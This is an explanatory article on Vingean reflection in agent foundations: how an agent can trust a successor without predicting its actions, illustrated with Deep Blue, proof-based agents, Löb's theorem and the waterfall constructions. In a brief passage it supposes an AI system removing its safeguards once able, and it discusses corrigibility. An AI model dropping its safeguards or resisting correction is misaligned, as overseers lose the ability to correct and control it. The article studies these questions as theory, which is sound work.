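# Vingean reflection: trusting another agent without predicting its detailed actions

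## What does it mean to trust an agent without predicting its actions?

Vingean reflection is reasoning about an agent whose exact future actions the reasoner cannot predict. That agent is often more capable than the reasoner, or is the reasoner's future self. The term comes from agent foundations, a branch of theoretical research that uses logic, probability and decision theory to study idealised decision-makers. An agent must decide whether to build or rely on another before it knows what the other will do, and researchers study what could justify that decision.

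The usual example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. In *Vingean reflection*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016) points out that its programmers decided to run the machine without knowing which moves it would play or how Kasparov would answer them. But they knew that it searched through trees of possible moves and replies, scored the positions it reached and played the move that came out best. This gave them good grounds to conclude, without reference to any particular move, that the machine was trying to win and was going about it effectively.

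Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an article on a website that explains AI alignment, argues that Deep Blue's programmers could not have foreseen its moves even if they had tried harder. Anyone who knew exactly where Deep Blue would play could play at least as well by making the same moves. So a person who writes a program that plays better than any human cannot foresee its moves unaided. The argument holds only in domains too complicated for perfect play. In noughts and crosses, a child can learn never to lose, and a supercomputer has no better moves to surprise the child with.

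A reader's comment under the article objects that a person could work out every one of Deep Blue's moves by following its program with pencil and paper. That is true, but Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so a person examining one position a second would need more than six years to redo a single second of its search. The argument concerns what a predictor can work out in the time available before deciding whether to play the game.

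### Origins

The idea that a sufficiently intelligent machine could improve itself has long been standard among AI researchers. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) dates it to the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth workshop, the meeting that gave the field its name. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good observed that each machine could design a better one, and he called the result an "intelligence explosion". In 1993 Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, stressed how hard it is for people to predict the behaviour of agents smarter than they are.

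Together, the two remarks raise a problem. If people build only the first machine in Good's series, everything afterwards depends on how well that machine judges its successors, whether these are agents it builds or later versions of itself. The machine then faces Vinge's difficulty, since it has to judge its successors without foreseeing what they will do.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, turned this into a formal problem. They modelled a self-modifying AI as an agent whose decision system approves the construction of highly similar agents with similar goals, which can then approve further agents. Löb's theorem, a result about what a proof system can prove about its own proofs, caused problems for their most direct construction. Two years later, Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares devoted a report, *Vingean Reflection*, to the general problem. Its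 abstract, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) printed in its *New report*, explains that a self-improving agent must reason abstractly about smarter successors because if it could predict their actions in detail, it would already be as smart as they are.

### Trust and tiling

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) defines trust as a relation between two "agent-moments", each an agent at the instant of making one decision. The trustor trusts the trustee if, given the opportunity to modify the trustee, the trustor does not prefer to do so. The two may be separate agents, or the same agent on Monday and on Tuesday.

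One agent trusts another only relative to a particular set of possible modifications. Before a game, Deep Blue's programmers would leave the machine alone if the only change available were to replace its moves with their own, but they would install faster chips if offered them. They therefore trust the machine relative to the first set of changes but not the second. Trust under this definition can also be mistaken, since a trustor with false beliefs may leave a terrible successor unmodified. Most of the theory is about the separate question of whether the trust is justified.

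Expected utility makes "prefer" precise. A utility function u gives every outcome a number, higher for outcomes that the agent likes better. The expected utility of an option a is the average of these numbers, weighted by the probability p that the agent assigns to each outcome x if it takes that option:

> E(u | a) = Σₓ p(x | a) · u(x)

The probabilities are the agent's own beliefs and need not match any objective frequency. Say that a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0, and that the programmers give their machine a 50% chance of winning and a 30% chance of drawing. The expected utility of letting it play is 0.5 + 0.15 = 0.65. If they would expect 0.05 from playing their own moves against Kasparov, they prefer to let the machine play. In general, a trustor trusts a trustee relative to a set M of modifications when

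> E(u | leave the trustee alone) ≥ E(u | make modification m), for every m in M.

This condition doesn't include any of the trustee's actions. The difficulty for the trustor is obtaining the number on the left.

A modification changes the trustee's policy, the rule that assigns an action to every observation. Demski and colleagues count memory as part of the observation, so a policy specifies what the agent does given anything it might see or remember. A chess machine's policy, written out in full, would be an immense book with a reply to every position. Deep Blue's programmers had only a program that worked out each reply when the position came up, and one can know every line of a program without knowing the policy it produces.

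Tiling extends trust along a chain of successors. A set of properties tiles when an agent that has them does not want to change them in itself or in its successors. The agent at one moment then trusts its later self and its successors with modifications that could remove the properties. The term comes from geometry, where one tile repeats across a plane. Demski and colleagues find it generally implausible that a desirable property would tile by itself. For example, the argument that an AI system will keep avoiding catastrophic harm might depend on how carefully it examines proposed changes to its own code. If that care does not persist, the argument no longer holds for later versions of the system. They therefore usually want to know whether a whole abstract description of an agent tiles. The description can leave out the hardware, as long as the hardware runs the software faithfully.

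### Who trusts whom

Trustor and trustee need not both be machines, and Demski and colleagues have four pairings in mind.

When an AI system is deciding whether to trust another AI system or its own later self, the question is whether safeguards will survive. A system that starts out safe is of limited use if it would remove its safeguards once it could. This matters even if nobody plans to let the system modify itself. In *understanding trust*, a grant proposal on the funding site Manifund, Demski writes that if a system would drop its constraints given the chance, its designers are in effect in a fight with it, because they must avoid ever giving it that chance.

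In the agent-to-agent pairing, which is more abstract, tiling serves as a test of rationality. If agents who follow a decision theory would choose to switch to a different one, the theory is flawed by its own standards. Causal decision theory, under which an agent considers only the effects of its actions, fails this test in Newcomb's problem. The player can take a closed box alone or also take an open box containing a small prize. A reliable predictor has already put a large prize in the closed box only if it expected the player to leave the open one. The causal decision theorist takes both boxes, since the choice can't change what is in them. But if the same agent could rewrite itself before the predictor examined it, it would become an agent that takes only the closed box.

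When the trustor is a human and the trustee is an AI, the theory bears on a version of the alignment problem, namely whether people who built AI systems according to some proposal would have reason to wish they had built them differently. Demski and colleagues think this case is perhaps more important than trust between AIs, because human-to-AI results help identify which properties are desirable, whereas AI-to-AI results help preserve them.

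In the reverse case, an AI system trusts a human. This is one way to think about corrigibility, which means roughly that an AI system lets people correct it or shut it down. When someone comes to modify the system, it should not want to interfere, whether by preventing the person or by encouraging them. The definition of trust is the same, although the human may well be less capable than the AI system.

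### The Vingean principle

Trust is easy to establish if one can work out what an agent will do in every situation and check that one approves. Backward induction, a standard method in game theory, works this way. It starts with the last decision in a game, finds what the player there will choose, treats that choice as fixed and steps back to the decision before. Soares and Fallenstein reject it as a tool for reasoning about smarter successors, because a parent agent that could check its successor's behaviour in all scenarios would already know all the successor's actions, and the successor would not be smarter in any way. Demski, in the Manifund proposal, calls trust in a process trivial when one already knows its output. An account of trust limited to that case would tell people how to trust an AI system only if they already knew exactly what it would do in every situation.

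Demski and colleagues, who credit the Vingean principle to Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, say that a tiling result has to cover the case in which "the trustor cannot predict in advance what the trustee will do", so trust has to come from more abstract reasoning about the trustee's properties. This is a requirement on theories, whereas Arbital's "Vinge's Principle" is a factual claim about what weaker agents can foresee. A trustor may know some or even all of the trustee's actions, but the theory must not depend on that knowledge. The requirement is harder to meet than it looks, because the ordinary model of an expected-utility maximiser assumes logical omniscience, meaning that the reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, and hence everything that follows from a successor's program.

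The difference shows in the form of the trustor's argument. A trustor that predicts its successor reasons: "the successor will do b, and b is good." A trustor that respects the principle reasons: "whatever the successor does, if its rule selects it, is good." Write S(o) for the action that the successor's rule selects at observation o. The two thoughts become:

> S(o) = b, and b is good at o.
>
> For every o and every b: if S(o) = b, then b is good at o.

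In the first line, b is a particular action that the trustor has to know. In the second line, o and b are placeholders governed by the quantifier "for every". A trustor can be certain of the second line without being able to give one true example of S(o) = b. This is what Yudkowsky means when he writes that an agent should talk about its successor's actions only inside quantifiers. Arbital applies the same rule to the successor's sensory information and internal state, which the trustor also cannot know in advance.

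Adding a quantifier is not enough, however. If the successor will only ever face three situations, the trustor can establish the second line by looking up the three actions and approving each, which is still prediction. The trustor has to reason about how the successor chooses its actions. Soares and Fallenstein make a related point by comparing a "smart" drone with an artificial general that must run an entire war. Existing program verification techniques could ensure that the drone obeys certain rules of engagement, but verifying the general would be an entirely different problem, because it has far more autonomy and will come up with strategies that nobody expected.

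### A program that looks for factors

A small case shows how reasoning through the rule works. Someone has to approve a program that receives a huge number N, several hundred digits long, and must return a factor of it: a whole number greater than 1 and smaller than N that divides N exactly. The approver does not know a factor of N and has no practical way of finding one. The program works like this:

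1. A search routine proposes two whole numbers, p and q, both greater than 1.
2. The program multiplies them.
3. If the product equals N, the program returns p and stops. Otherwise it goes back to step 1.

For a small number such as 8051, the search might find the factors 83 and 97, and multiplying them confirms the result. For a 600-digit number, the search may take impractically long, but a computer can still do the multiplication in a tiny fraction of a second.

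The approver now supposes that the program returns some number p. The program can return a number only at step 3, and only when p times q equals N, so p is a factor of N. Both p and q are greater than 1, so p is also smaller than N. This argument holds for every p the program could return, so the approver doesn't need to know which one it will be. The approver doesn't need to understand the search routine either. The approval would still be valid if someone replaced the routine with a far cleverer one, built on mathematics the approver can't follow.

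The argument shows only that the program never returns a wrong number. A program that searches forever also meets that standard, but it is useless. To expect an answer by Friday, the approver does need to know something about the search. The argument also assumes that the search routine only proposes numbers. The approver would need to separately examine a routine that could overwrite step 3 or take over other people's computers to search for p.

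Factoring is also unusual in that checking an answer, by multiplication, takes much less work than finding one. Deep Blue's programmers had no such check for a chess move. Knowing how the machine searched gave them high confidence, but not proof, that its moves were good. A successor acting in the world would mostly face decisions that, like chess moves, can't be checked so easily.

### Actions, results and the quality of results

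The approver of the factoring program cannot predict the steps of the search or the number it will produce, but can predict that the number will be a correct factor. The same distinction applies in chess to the next move, the final position and the fact that the final position is a win. Arbital notes that the stronger people believe a chess program to be, the surer they are that it will win and the less sure they are of its next move.

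Trusting an agent requires predicting how good the outcome will be. The figure of 0.65 for letting the machine play summarises the programmers' beliefs about wins, draws and losses, which they can hold without picturing any final position.

Predicting an agent's actions does not guarantee trust in it. A patient may know every dose and date of an experimental treatment and have no idea whether it will help. Likewise, a trustor may work hard to establish that its successor will do b and be no closer to knowing whether b is good.

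The agent's decisions also have to be good by the trustor's standard. In the chess and factoring examples, that standard is rarely in doubt, because the rules of chess define a win and arithmetic defines a factor. But suppose a teacher wants a chess program to keep a discouraged pupil interested in the game. The stronger the program is, the more confident the teacher can be that it will beat the pupil, but its strength is no reason to expect that it will keep the pupil interested. Demski therefore wants an AI system's trust in its future self to be based on understanding how that self will make decisions, and in particular on reasoning that it will have the same goals in mind when it makes them.

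### Thinking for another minute

An agent may also need this kind of trust in its own future thinking, even if it will be no smarter then. A chess player with the clock running might have a move in mind and be deciding whether to play it now or think for another minute. Yudkowsky remarks that a player able to model itself would not spend the minute if it thought its further thinking would be aimed at losing. Yet it cannot know in advance what those thoughts will be. If it could, it would already have had them, and the minute would be wasted.

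The definitions apply to this case unchanged. The trustor is the player now, and the trustee is the player a minute later. The trustor can modify the trustee by cutting the thinking short and playing the move currently in mind. The player leaves its later self alone if it believes a statement of the quantified form, such as "whatever move my way of thinking selects will probably improve on this one by more than the minute is worth."

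The player sees the position and knows the rules, and together these settle which moves are good. It is uncertain only because it has not done the calculation. Researchers call this kind of uncertainty, about facts that one could settle by calculating but has not, logical uncertainty. Demski has come to think "computational uncertainty" is a clearer term. Every agent whose thinking takes time has this uncertainty, including agents that never build a successor or modify their own code. Yudkowsky therefore suggests that the problem may affect much more of the design of advanced cognitive systems than one would think at first.

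The example of the minute on the clock also shows how an agent can come to disapprove of its own thinking. Arbital's *Vingean reflection* calls an agent reflectively stable when it wants to think the way it currently thinks. A player who has noticed that thinking for longer tends to make it abandon good moves is not stable in this sense. It has a reason to stop early, even without knowing what it would have thought.

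## What stops an agent that acts on proofs from trusting its successor?

An agent that approves a successor without predicting its actions must establish a statement that begins "for every observation and every action". Formal logic handles such statements well. A formal system consists of axioms in a precise language and rules for deriving other sentences from them. Examples are Peano arithmetic (PA), which describes the whole numbers, and ZFC, the set theory on which most of mathematics rests. A proof is a finite list of lines, each either an axiom or derived from earlier lines by a rule, so a simple program can check it.

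An agent that acts on proofs isn't logically omniscient, because it knows a theorem only once it has a proof. A short proof can also cover infinitely many cases that the agent hasn't looked at. MIRI conceded in a 2015 abstract that real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs, but called proof the best formal model of abstract reasoning then available.

Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, give two further reasons for starting with proofs. First, although logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world, it is a natural one for reasoning about source code, and a self-improving system would probably use it when it needed very high confidence in some property of its next version. Second, they expect many of the problems with proofs to arise in other frameworks too. In slides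 on formal methods, Kumar (2017) calls proofs about AI systems premature because it is still unclear what to prove about them. He makes an exception for reasoning about more powerful agents, where he thinks formal methods could already help.

### The suggester and the verifier

In their 2013 draft paper on tiling agents, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff study agents that take an action only when they have a proof that it will achieve a goal G. Fallenstein and Soares describe a design for such an agent with two parts, a suggester and a verifier. The suggester can be any program, even one nobody understands. It receives an observation and returns an action b with a purported proof, in a fixed formal system T, that b leads to G. The verifier is a simple program that checks the proof line by line. If the proof is valid, the agent does b. Otherwise it takes a fallback action its builders chose in advance.

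Suppose the agent looks after a greenhouse on a frosty night, and G is that the temperature stays above 5°C until morning. The fallback is to run the heater at full power. The builders have proved in T that this is enough. The suggester looks for a plan that uses less power, such as running the heater at 40% with the blinds closed. If it proposes opening the vents, it will have no valid proof, so the heater runs at full power.

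Fallenstein and Soares themselves use a slightly different standard. Their verifier asks for a proof that the proposed action a has at least as high an expected utility as the fallback, given the observation o:

> EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, fallback(o))

The fallback can then be to "do nothing", which is unlikely to cause a global catastrophe. The same difficulty arises under both standards, and G is easier to follow.

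The design closely resembles Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. The idea is still in use in Amin's *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, which proposes that self-modifying programs should have to supply a proof with each modification.

A person can justify the greenhouse agent in a few lines. For any action the agent takes, T proves that the action leads to G. If T is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true, then the action does lead to G. Like the argument for the factoring program, this one doesn't require knowing the specific action, and it holds however clever the suggester is.

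### The step that the agent cannot take

Now suppose that the greenhouse agent considers building a successor with the same goal, the same system T and a much better suggester. In Fallenstein and Soares's model, building a successor is an action like any other, so the parent's own verifier requires a proof in T that it leads to G. The obvious approach is to repeat the person's argument inside T. Write L(b) for "b leads to G" and □L(b) for "T proves that b leads to G". The argument then has four steps:

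1. For every b, if the successor does b, then □L(b).
2. For every b, if □L(b), then L(b).
3. Therefore, for every b, if the successor does b, then L(b).
4. The successor will do something, so building it leads to G.

The parent can prove step 1 by reading the successor's code, which contains the verifier. Step 3 follows from the first two, and step 4 is safe because the fallback is always available. The parent must also know that its action installs the successor. Facts of this kind depend on the environment, and *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) describes one class of environments in which similar agents can prove what they need.

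That leaves step 2. The person accepted it because they believe T is sound, but the parent has to prove step 2 in T.

No consistent system T can prove all of its own soundness. Halbach (2026) gives a short proof in *Incompleteness, Reflection, and Implicit Commitment*. It uses Kurt Gödel's technique for writing a sentence γ that is equivalent, in T, to "T does not prove γ". Suppose that T did prove its own soundness.

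1. T proves "if □γ, then not γ", because of what γ means.
2. T also proves "if □γ, then γ", because that is part of its soundness.
3. Together these give a contradiction from □γ, so T proves "not □γ".
4. But "not □γ" is equivalent to γ, so T proves γ.
5. T can verify that this proof exists, so T proves □γ, which contradicts line 3.

The parent might hope to get by with less. It doesn't need to know that T is right about everything, and certainly not about odd sentences like γ. It only needs T to be right about sentences of the form "b leads to G", which concern heaters and vents. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955, rules this out too. It applies to any formal system that contains enough arithmetic to describe its own proofs. If such a system proves "if this system proves φ, then φ", then it already proves φ. In symbols, with ⊢ for "proves":

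> If T ⊢ (□φ → φ), then T ⊢ φ.

The theorem follows quickly from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose that T proves □φ → φ, and add to T the assumption that φ is false. The enlarged system then proves that T does not prove φ. But if T does not prove φ, adding "φ is false" to T cannot produce a contradiction. So the enlarged system proves that it is consistent, and by Gödel's theorem it is therefore inconsistent. Assuming that φ is false thus leads to a contradiction in T, so T proves φ.

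Now put L(b) in place of φ. If T proved step 2, it would prove □L(b) → L(b) for every action b, and by Löb's theorem it would therefore prove L(b) for every action b:

> If T ⊢ (□L(b) → L(b)) for every b, then T ⊢ L(b) for every b.

T would then prove that opening the vents in a frost keeps the greenhouse warm. The verifier would be useless, because a valid proof would exist for anything the suggester proposed. In Fallenstein and Soares's version, T would prove that every action is at least as good as the successor's fallback, which would make that fallback the worst possible policy.

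If T is an ordinary system such as ZFC, which mathematicians generally assume to be consistent, T does not prove step 2, so none of this happens. But the parent then has no proof that building the successor leads to G, so its verifier rejects the plan. Because of this problem, called the Löbian obstacle, an agent that acts on proofs cannot give general approval to a successor that relies on the same proof system. The obstacle arises even if the successor is neither stranger nor more powerful than its parent. Fallenstein and Soares treat leaving one's code unchanged as another choice of successor, so the agent can't approve its own future self by this argument either.

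### When the parent knows the action

The obstacle disappears if the parent knows what the successor will do. Suppose it runs the successor's code on tonight's observation and finds that the successor will set the heater to 40% and close the blinds. Call this action b₀. The parent can ask for the successor's proof of L(b₀), check it line by line and adopt it as its own. It then has proofs that the successor does b₀ and that b₀ leads to G, so it can conclude that the successor's action will lead to G without relying on T's soundness.

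Löb's theorem allows the parent to prove step 2 for a particular action b₀ once it has proved L(b₀). As Halbach notes, a consistent system can prove "if □φ, then φ" only when it already proves φ. But the parent doesn't know which b will matter, so it must prove step 2 for every b, including harmful actions. Yudkowsky's Vingean principle, that an agent should mention its successor's actions only inside quantifiers, requires this general proof and therefore creates the obstacle for two agents that share a proof system.

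The problem remains even if the successor has only a few possible actions. Suppose it can either run the heater at full power or open the vents. The parent has a proof that full power is enough, so it only has to rule out the vents. Since the successor opens the vents only if T proves that doing so leads to G, the parent would have to show that T does not prove this. But an inconsistent system proves every sentence, so showing that T fails to prove even one sentence amounts to showing that T is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, the parent can't do that in T. It could run the successor to see which action it takes, but Vingean reflection is supposed to work without predicting the successor's actions.

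### Continue, quit or explode

A small game shows what this inability can cost. Agents numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on take turns, and each chooses to continue, quit or explode. The payoffs for agent n are:

| Choice of agent n | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Quit | 0 |
| Explode | −10 |
| Continue | 1/2ⁿ plus the payoff from the next agent's choice |

If everyone continues forever, agent 1 receives ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …, which adds up to 1. If agent 1 continues and agent 2 explodes, agent 1 receives ½ − 10 = −9.5. So an agent should continue if its successors won't explode, and quit if the next one will.

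In this game, a fixed order of proof searches replaces the suggester. Each agent works through a list of pairs, each with an action and a number u, from the highest u to the lowest. It takes the first action for which PA proves that the payoff is at least u. Suppose every agent uses the numbers 1, ½ and 0, and tries exploding first at each number.

Agent 2 first checks whether PA proves that exploding is worth at least 1. Exploding is worth −10, so if PA's theorems are true, PA does not prove this. For the same reason, PA does not prove that exploding is worth at least ½ or at least 0, so Agent 2 will not explode.

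Agent 1 can't prove this. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, including that exploding is worth at least 1, and agent 2 would explode at its first search. A proof that agent 2 doesn't explode would therefore show that PA is consistent, and PA contains no such proof. So agent 1 can't rule out −9.5 as the result of continuing. It finds no proof that any action is worth at least 1 or at least ½. It also finds no proof that continuing is worth at least 0, but it easily proves this for quitting, which is worth exactly 0, so it quits.

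Agent 2 is in the same position with respect to agent 3, and it quits too. If agent 1 had continued, it would have received ½, and if they had all continued, it would have received 1. Instead, agent 1 gets nothing because it can't rule out an explosion that would not have happened. More generally, an agent quits in this way whenever its list includes some u above −9 and no higher than 0, and the next agent's first search is for a proof that exploding is worth at least some number above −10.

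The same agents can trust each other if they search for proofs in a different order. Suppose each agent n first looks for a proof that continuing is worth some amount just below 2/2ⁿ, the payoff if everyone from n onwards continues. If PA proves that all the agents continue, then it also proves that continuing is worth this much, so each agent's first search succeeds and they all continue. PA can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves "if PA proves that all the agents continue, then they all continue", and by Löb's theorem it proves that they all continue. This trust fails if an agent has to consider exploding before it reaches a correct estimate for continuing. The parent would therefore have to know the order in which its successor considers its options, but a cleverer successor may well use a different order.

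### Delegating proofs and delegating actions

The mathematician Nik Weaver distinguished trusting another agent's proofs from trusting its actions. His paper *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (2013) begins with a machine M that may perform an action α once it has verified a sentence A. To save time, M builds an assistant that looks for proofs in the same formal system and reports when it finds one.

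The assistant reports that it has proved A. M knows that the assistant reasons correctly within the system, so M can conclude that A is provable. But it can't conclude that A is true, for the same reason that the greenhouse agent couldn't prove step 2. M has to fetch the proof and check every line, even though it already knows the check will succeed. M can have the same difficulty with its own reasoning if it has a short proof that a proof of A exists, but the proof of A itself is too long for any machine to write out.

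Weaver points out that changing M's rules for acting fixes both cases. The designers can let M perform α when it has verified either A or "A is provable". Löb's theorem does not forbid this, because M acts on the weaker evidence without inferring that A is true. The designers already believe that the system is sound, so M does not have to establish this itself.

The change is not enough when the condition for acting is a general statement, such as "A(n) holds for every number n". M may be able to prove that each instance A(n) is provable and still be unable to prove the general statement. In Weaver's example, A(n) is "n is not the code number of a proof that 0 = 1". If n isn't the code number of such a proof, a finite check confirms it, so A(n) is provable. If it is, the system is inconsistent and proves everything, including A(n). M can use this argument to prove that every A(n) is provable.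 But "A(n) holds for every n" means that the system is consistent, which M can't prove. Weaver's repair, one of several proposed, adds a new predicate to the language.

Delegating actions is harder still. When the assistant reports a proof of A, M has to accept only one judgement about one known action. When M hands over control to a second agent, it has to affirm in advance that every judgement that agent might make is correct. An agent that rewrites its own code faces the same problem, because it wants to be sure that whatever it proves after the change will be true.

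As one solution, Weaver suggests letting the second agent think but not act. It finds proofs and passes them to the first agent, which decides what to do, so the problem becomes one of trusting an assistant. For a machine that modifies itself, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite. But the first agent then has to take part in every decision, so the pair can act only as fast as the first agent can approve, and the part of the machine that approves actions never improves.

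A post on the discussion site LessWrong, *escaping the loebian obstacle*, denies that the obstacle is a genuine problem and has the agent hold a belief about its logic that isn't one of its axioms. A commenter replied that the original proofs still seem valid and asked, reasonably, how such a belief would interact with the rest of the agent's reasoning. A belief outside the formal system can change what an agent does, as Weaver's revised rule for acting shows, but the proposal has to specify the new rule and show that it covers delegation as well as single actions.

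### One level down at each handover

The simplest way to supply step 2 is to give the parent a stronger system than its successor. Fallenstein and Soares, following Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, start with ZFC and call it T₀. To get T₁, they add an axiom for every formula φ stating that if T₀ proves φ, then φ is true. T₂ adds the same axioms about T₁, and so on:

> Tₙ₊₁ = Tₙ + "if Tₙ proves φ, then φ", for every φ

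Halbach traces this way of building ever stronger systems to Alan Turing's 1939 work. It reflects how people treat systems they trust. Anyone who accepts T₀ ought to accept that T₀ is sound, although this doesn't follow from T₀'s axioms. But adding that claim to T₀ produces a new system, T₁, and the new axioms don't cover T₁'s own soundness.

Now let the parent use T₅ and the successor use T₄. Step 2 becomes "for every b, if T₄ proves L(b), then L(b)", which is among T₅'s axioms in all but wording. Löb's theorem doesn't interfere, because the parent is vouching for a different system from the one it reasons in. The parent can approve its successor without knowing any of its actions. The T₄ agent can then approve one that uses T₃, and so on:

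> T₅ → T₄ → T₃ → T₂ → T₁ → T₀

After five handovers, an agent is using T₀, which has no axioms that would let the agent trust a lower system. The agent therefore can't approve any further successor by this argument, not even an exact copy of itself. Fallenstein and Soares start their example at T₇, which allows seven rewrites, and they consider the solution unsatisfactory.

Starting at a higher level only delays running out of levels. An agent that started at level one million and replaced itself once a second would run out in less than twelve days. Each successor is also weaker than its parent in one respect, however much better its suggester is. The parent at level 5 can prove that T₄ is consistent, but its successor at level 4 cannot. If an excellent action can be justified only by a proof in T₅, the successor's verifier will reject it.

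The same loss appears in working software. In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) used HOL4, a program that builds and checks proofs in higher-order logic. They described this logic inside itself, creating an outer copy and an inner copy, and wanted the outer copy to accept whatever the inner copy proves. The outer copy's usual axioms were not enough to establish this, so they assumed that a sufficiently large infinite collection exists. They could then derive "if the inner copy proves φ, then φ". But the inner copy could not reuse the assumption to justify trusting a third copy inside itself. To verify systems that replace themselves more than once, they had to assume an infinite hierarchy of such collections.

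## How far do the ways around Löb's theorem get?

An agent that can trust only weaker systems eventually runs out of them, because the sequence T₅, T₄, T₃ and so on ends at T₀. Yudkowsky's co-author Marcello Herreshoff looked for an endless sequence in which every system proves that the next one is sound. With such a sequence, the greenhouse agent could approve a successor, which could approve another, without limit.

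### Marcello's waterfall

The simplest attempt starts from PA and adds, at every level n, the axioms "if the system at level n + 1 proves φ, then φ". Each definition refers to the next, and the chain never reaches a system that one can define on its own. Stiennon, in *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined*, reports a proof by Will Sawin and Benja Fallenstein that exactly one sequence fits a definition of this kind. Unfortunately, every system in this sequence is inconsistent. To see why, let U be PA plus the assumption that at least one system in the sequence is consistent. U can then reason as follows:

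1. Some level n has a consistent system.
2. That system contains PA and proves that the system at level n + 1 is consistent. It therefore proves everything that U proves.
3. A consistent system cannot prove everything that an inconsistent one proves, so U is consistent.

U proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent. PA therefore refutes the assumption and proves that no system in the sequence is consistent.

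The version in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper, known as Marcello's waterfall, avoids this by adding a cut-off:

> Wₙ = PA + "if n is not the code number of a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then whatever Wₙ₊₁ proves is true"

An agent that uses W₀ can decode the number 0 and confirm that it isn't such a proof. It then has the general statement it needs about a successor that uses W₁, namely that any action leads to the goal if W₁ proves that it does. The successor makes the same check for the number 1, and so on. If ZFC is consistent, every check succeeds. But PA can't prove in advance that they all will, because that would amount to proving that ZFC is consistent. Without this general fact, the argument about U fails. Weaver also notes that the agents' deductive power never falls below a level fixed at the start.

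The waterfall's systems are consistent if ZFC is, but they are not sound, because each of them proves that ZFC is inconsistent. Let D be the statement that every Wₙ proves this, and suppose that PA proves D. Then each Wₙ, which contains PA, proves that Wₙ₊₁ proves that ZFC is inconsistent. If n is not the code number of a contradiction, the axioms of Wₙ imply that whatever Wₙ₊₁ proves is true. If n is the code number of a contradiction, ZFC is inconsistent. In both cases Wₙ proves that ZFC is inconsistent, so D holds. This argument can be formalized in PA, so PA proves "if PA proves D, then D", and by Löb's theorem it proves D.

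Every agent in the waterfall therefore concludes that the cut-off applies at some later level, although it doesn't apply at any level anyone will ever check. In a note from a December 2013 workshop, Yudkowsky reports a theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong which shows that a better cut-off wouldn't help. If each theory in an infinite series extending PA proves that the next is sound, all of them have only "nonstandard" models, which contain extra numbers beyond those you can reach by counting up from 0.

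### The procrastination paradox

Yudkowsky calls this result the Procrastination Theorem because of what such agents do when they have no deadline. Suppose that a different agent is in charge each day, and they all share the goal that somebody presses a certain button. It doesn't matter when. The agent on day n uses the system Wₙ. It presses the button by default and waits only if it can prove that somebody will press the button even if it doesn't do so today. Agent 1 reasons:

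1. Tomorrow, agent 2 will either press the button or wait.
2. If agent 2 presses it, the goal is met.
3. If agent 2 waits, it must have a proof in W₂ that somebody will press the button later.
4. Whatever W₂ proves is true, so somebody will.
5. The goal is met in both cases, so waiting today is fine.

Agent 2 reasons the same way about agent 3, and agent 3 about agent 4. They all wait, so nobody ever presses the button, even though each has a valid proof from its own axioms that somebody will.

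If the agents had found no proofs, the first would have pressed the button by default. Fallenstein and Soares therefore see a benefit in the Löbian obstacle, because an agent that uses ordinary ZFC can't justify waiting and so presses the button. They conclude that a good solution to the obstacle must not bring the paradox back. They also point out that the informal argument requires only enough trust in the next agent's reasoning, whatever form that reasoning takes. A system by Paul Christiano and colleagues that used probabilities to get around Löb's theorem had almost the same problem.

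A comment on the Alignment Forum, under *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, objects that the agents have made a mistake about recursion. They have shown that each day's success follows from the next day's, but they have no final day to start from. If every chain of successors must end, because the universe is finite or because the first agent has built in a limit, some agent will press the button. This is a good diagnosis, since the waterfall's false axioms do imply that there is a last level when there isn't one. But if the number of successors is limited in advance, the agent can rewrite itself only so many times, which was also the problem with T₅ and T₄.

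### Trusting only that the next system is consistent

The consistency waterfall asks for less. Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* (2013), describes it as joint work with Christiano. The cut-off stays, but each system now proves only that the next one never contradicts itself:

> Cₙ = PA + "if n is not the code number of a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then Cₙ₊₁ is consistent"

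For some goals this is enough. Suppose the goal is for the greenhouse never to fall below 5°C, and the successor has a proof in C₁ that its plan will achieve this. If the plan failed, it would fail at some particular minute. If a computer could simulate the world, a finite calculation up to that minute would reveal the failure, and PA can prove the result of any finite calculation. C₁ would then prove both that the plan works and that it doesn't. The parent can prove that C₁ is consistent, so it can conclude that the plan works, whatever the plan is. Fallenstein's example of such a goal is "do not destroy the world".

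The argument does not apply to the button. If nobody ever presses it, checking any finite number of days can't confirm this, so a false proof that somebody will press it need not lead to a contradiction. The agent can't approve waiting, so it presses the button.

Unlike the first waterfall, this one is sound if ZFC is consistent. Suppose that ZFC were inconsistent, and let n be the code number of the first proof of a contradiction. Cₙ would then add nothing to PA. Cₙ₋₁ would add only that PA is consistent, Cₙ₋₂ that this slightly stronger system is consistent, and so on up to C₀. ZFC proves that all these systems are consistent, so it proves "if ZFC is inconsistent, then C₀ is consistent", or equivalently "if C₀ is inconsistent, then ZFC is consistent". Now suppose that C₀ were inconsistent. ZFC would prove this and therefore prove its own consistency, which by Gödel's theorem only an inconsistent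 system can do. So if ZFC is consistent, C₀ is too. It follows that C₁ is consistent, because otherwise C₀ would prove C₁ inconsistent and contradict its own axiom. The same argument applies to C₂ and all later systems. Each system's axiom about the next is therefore true.

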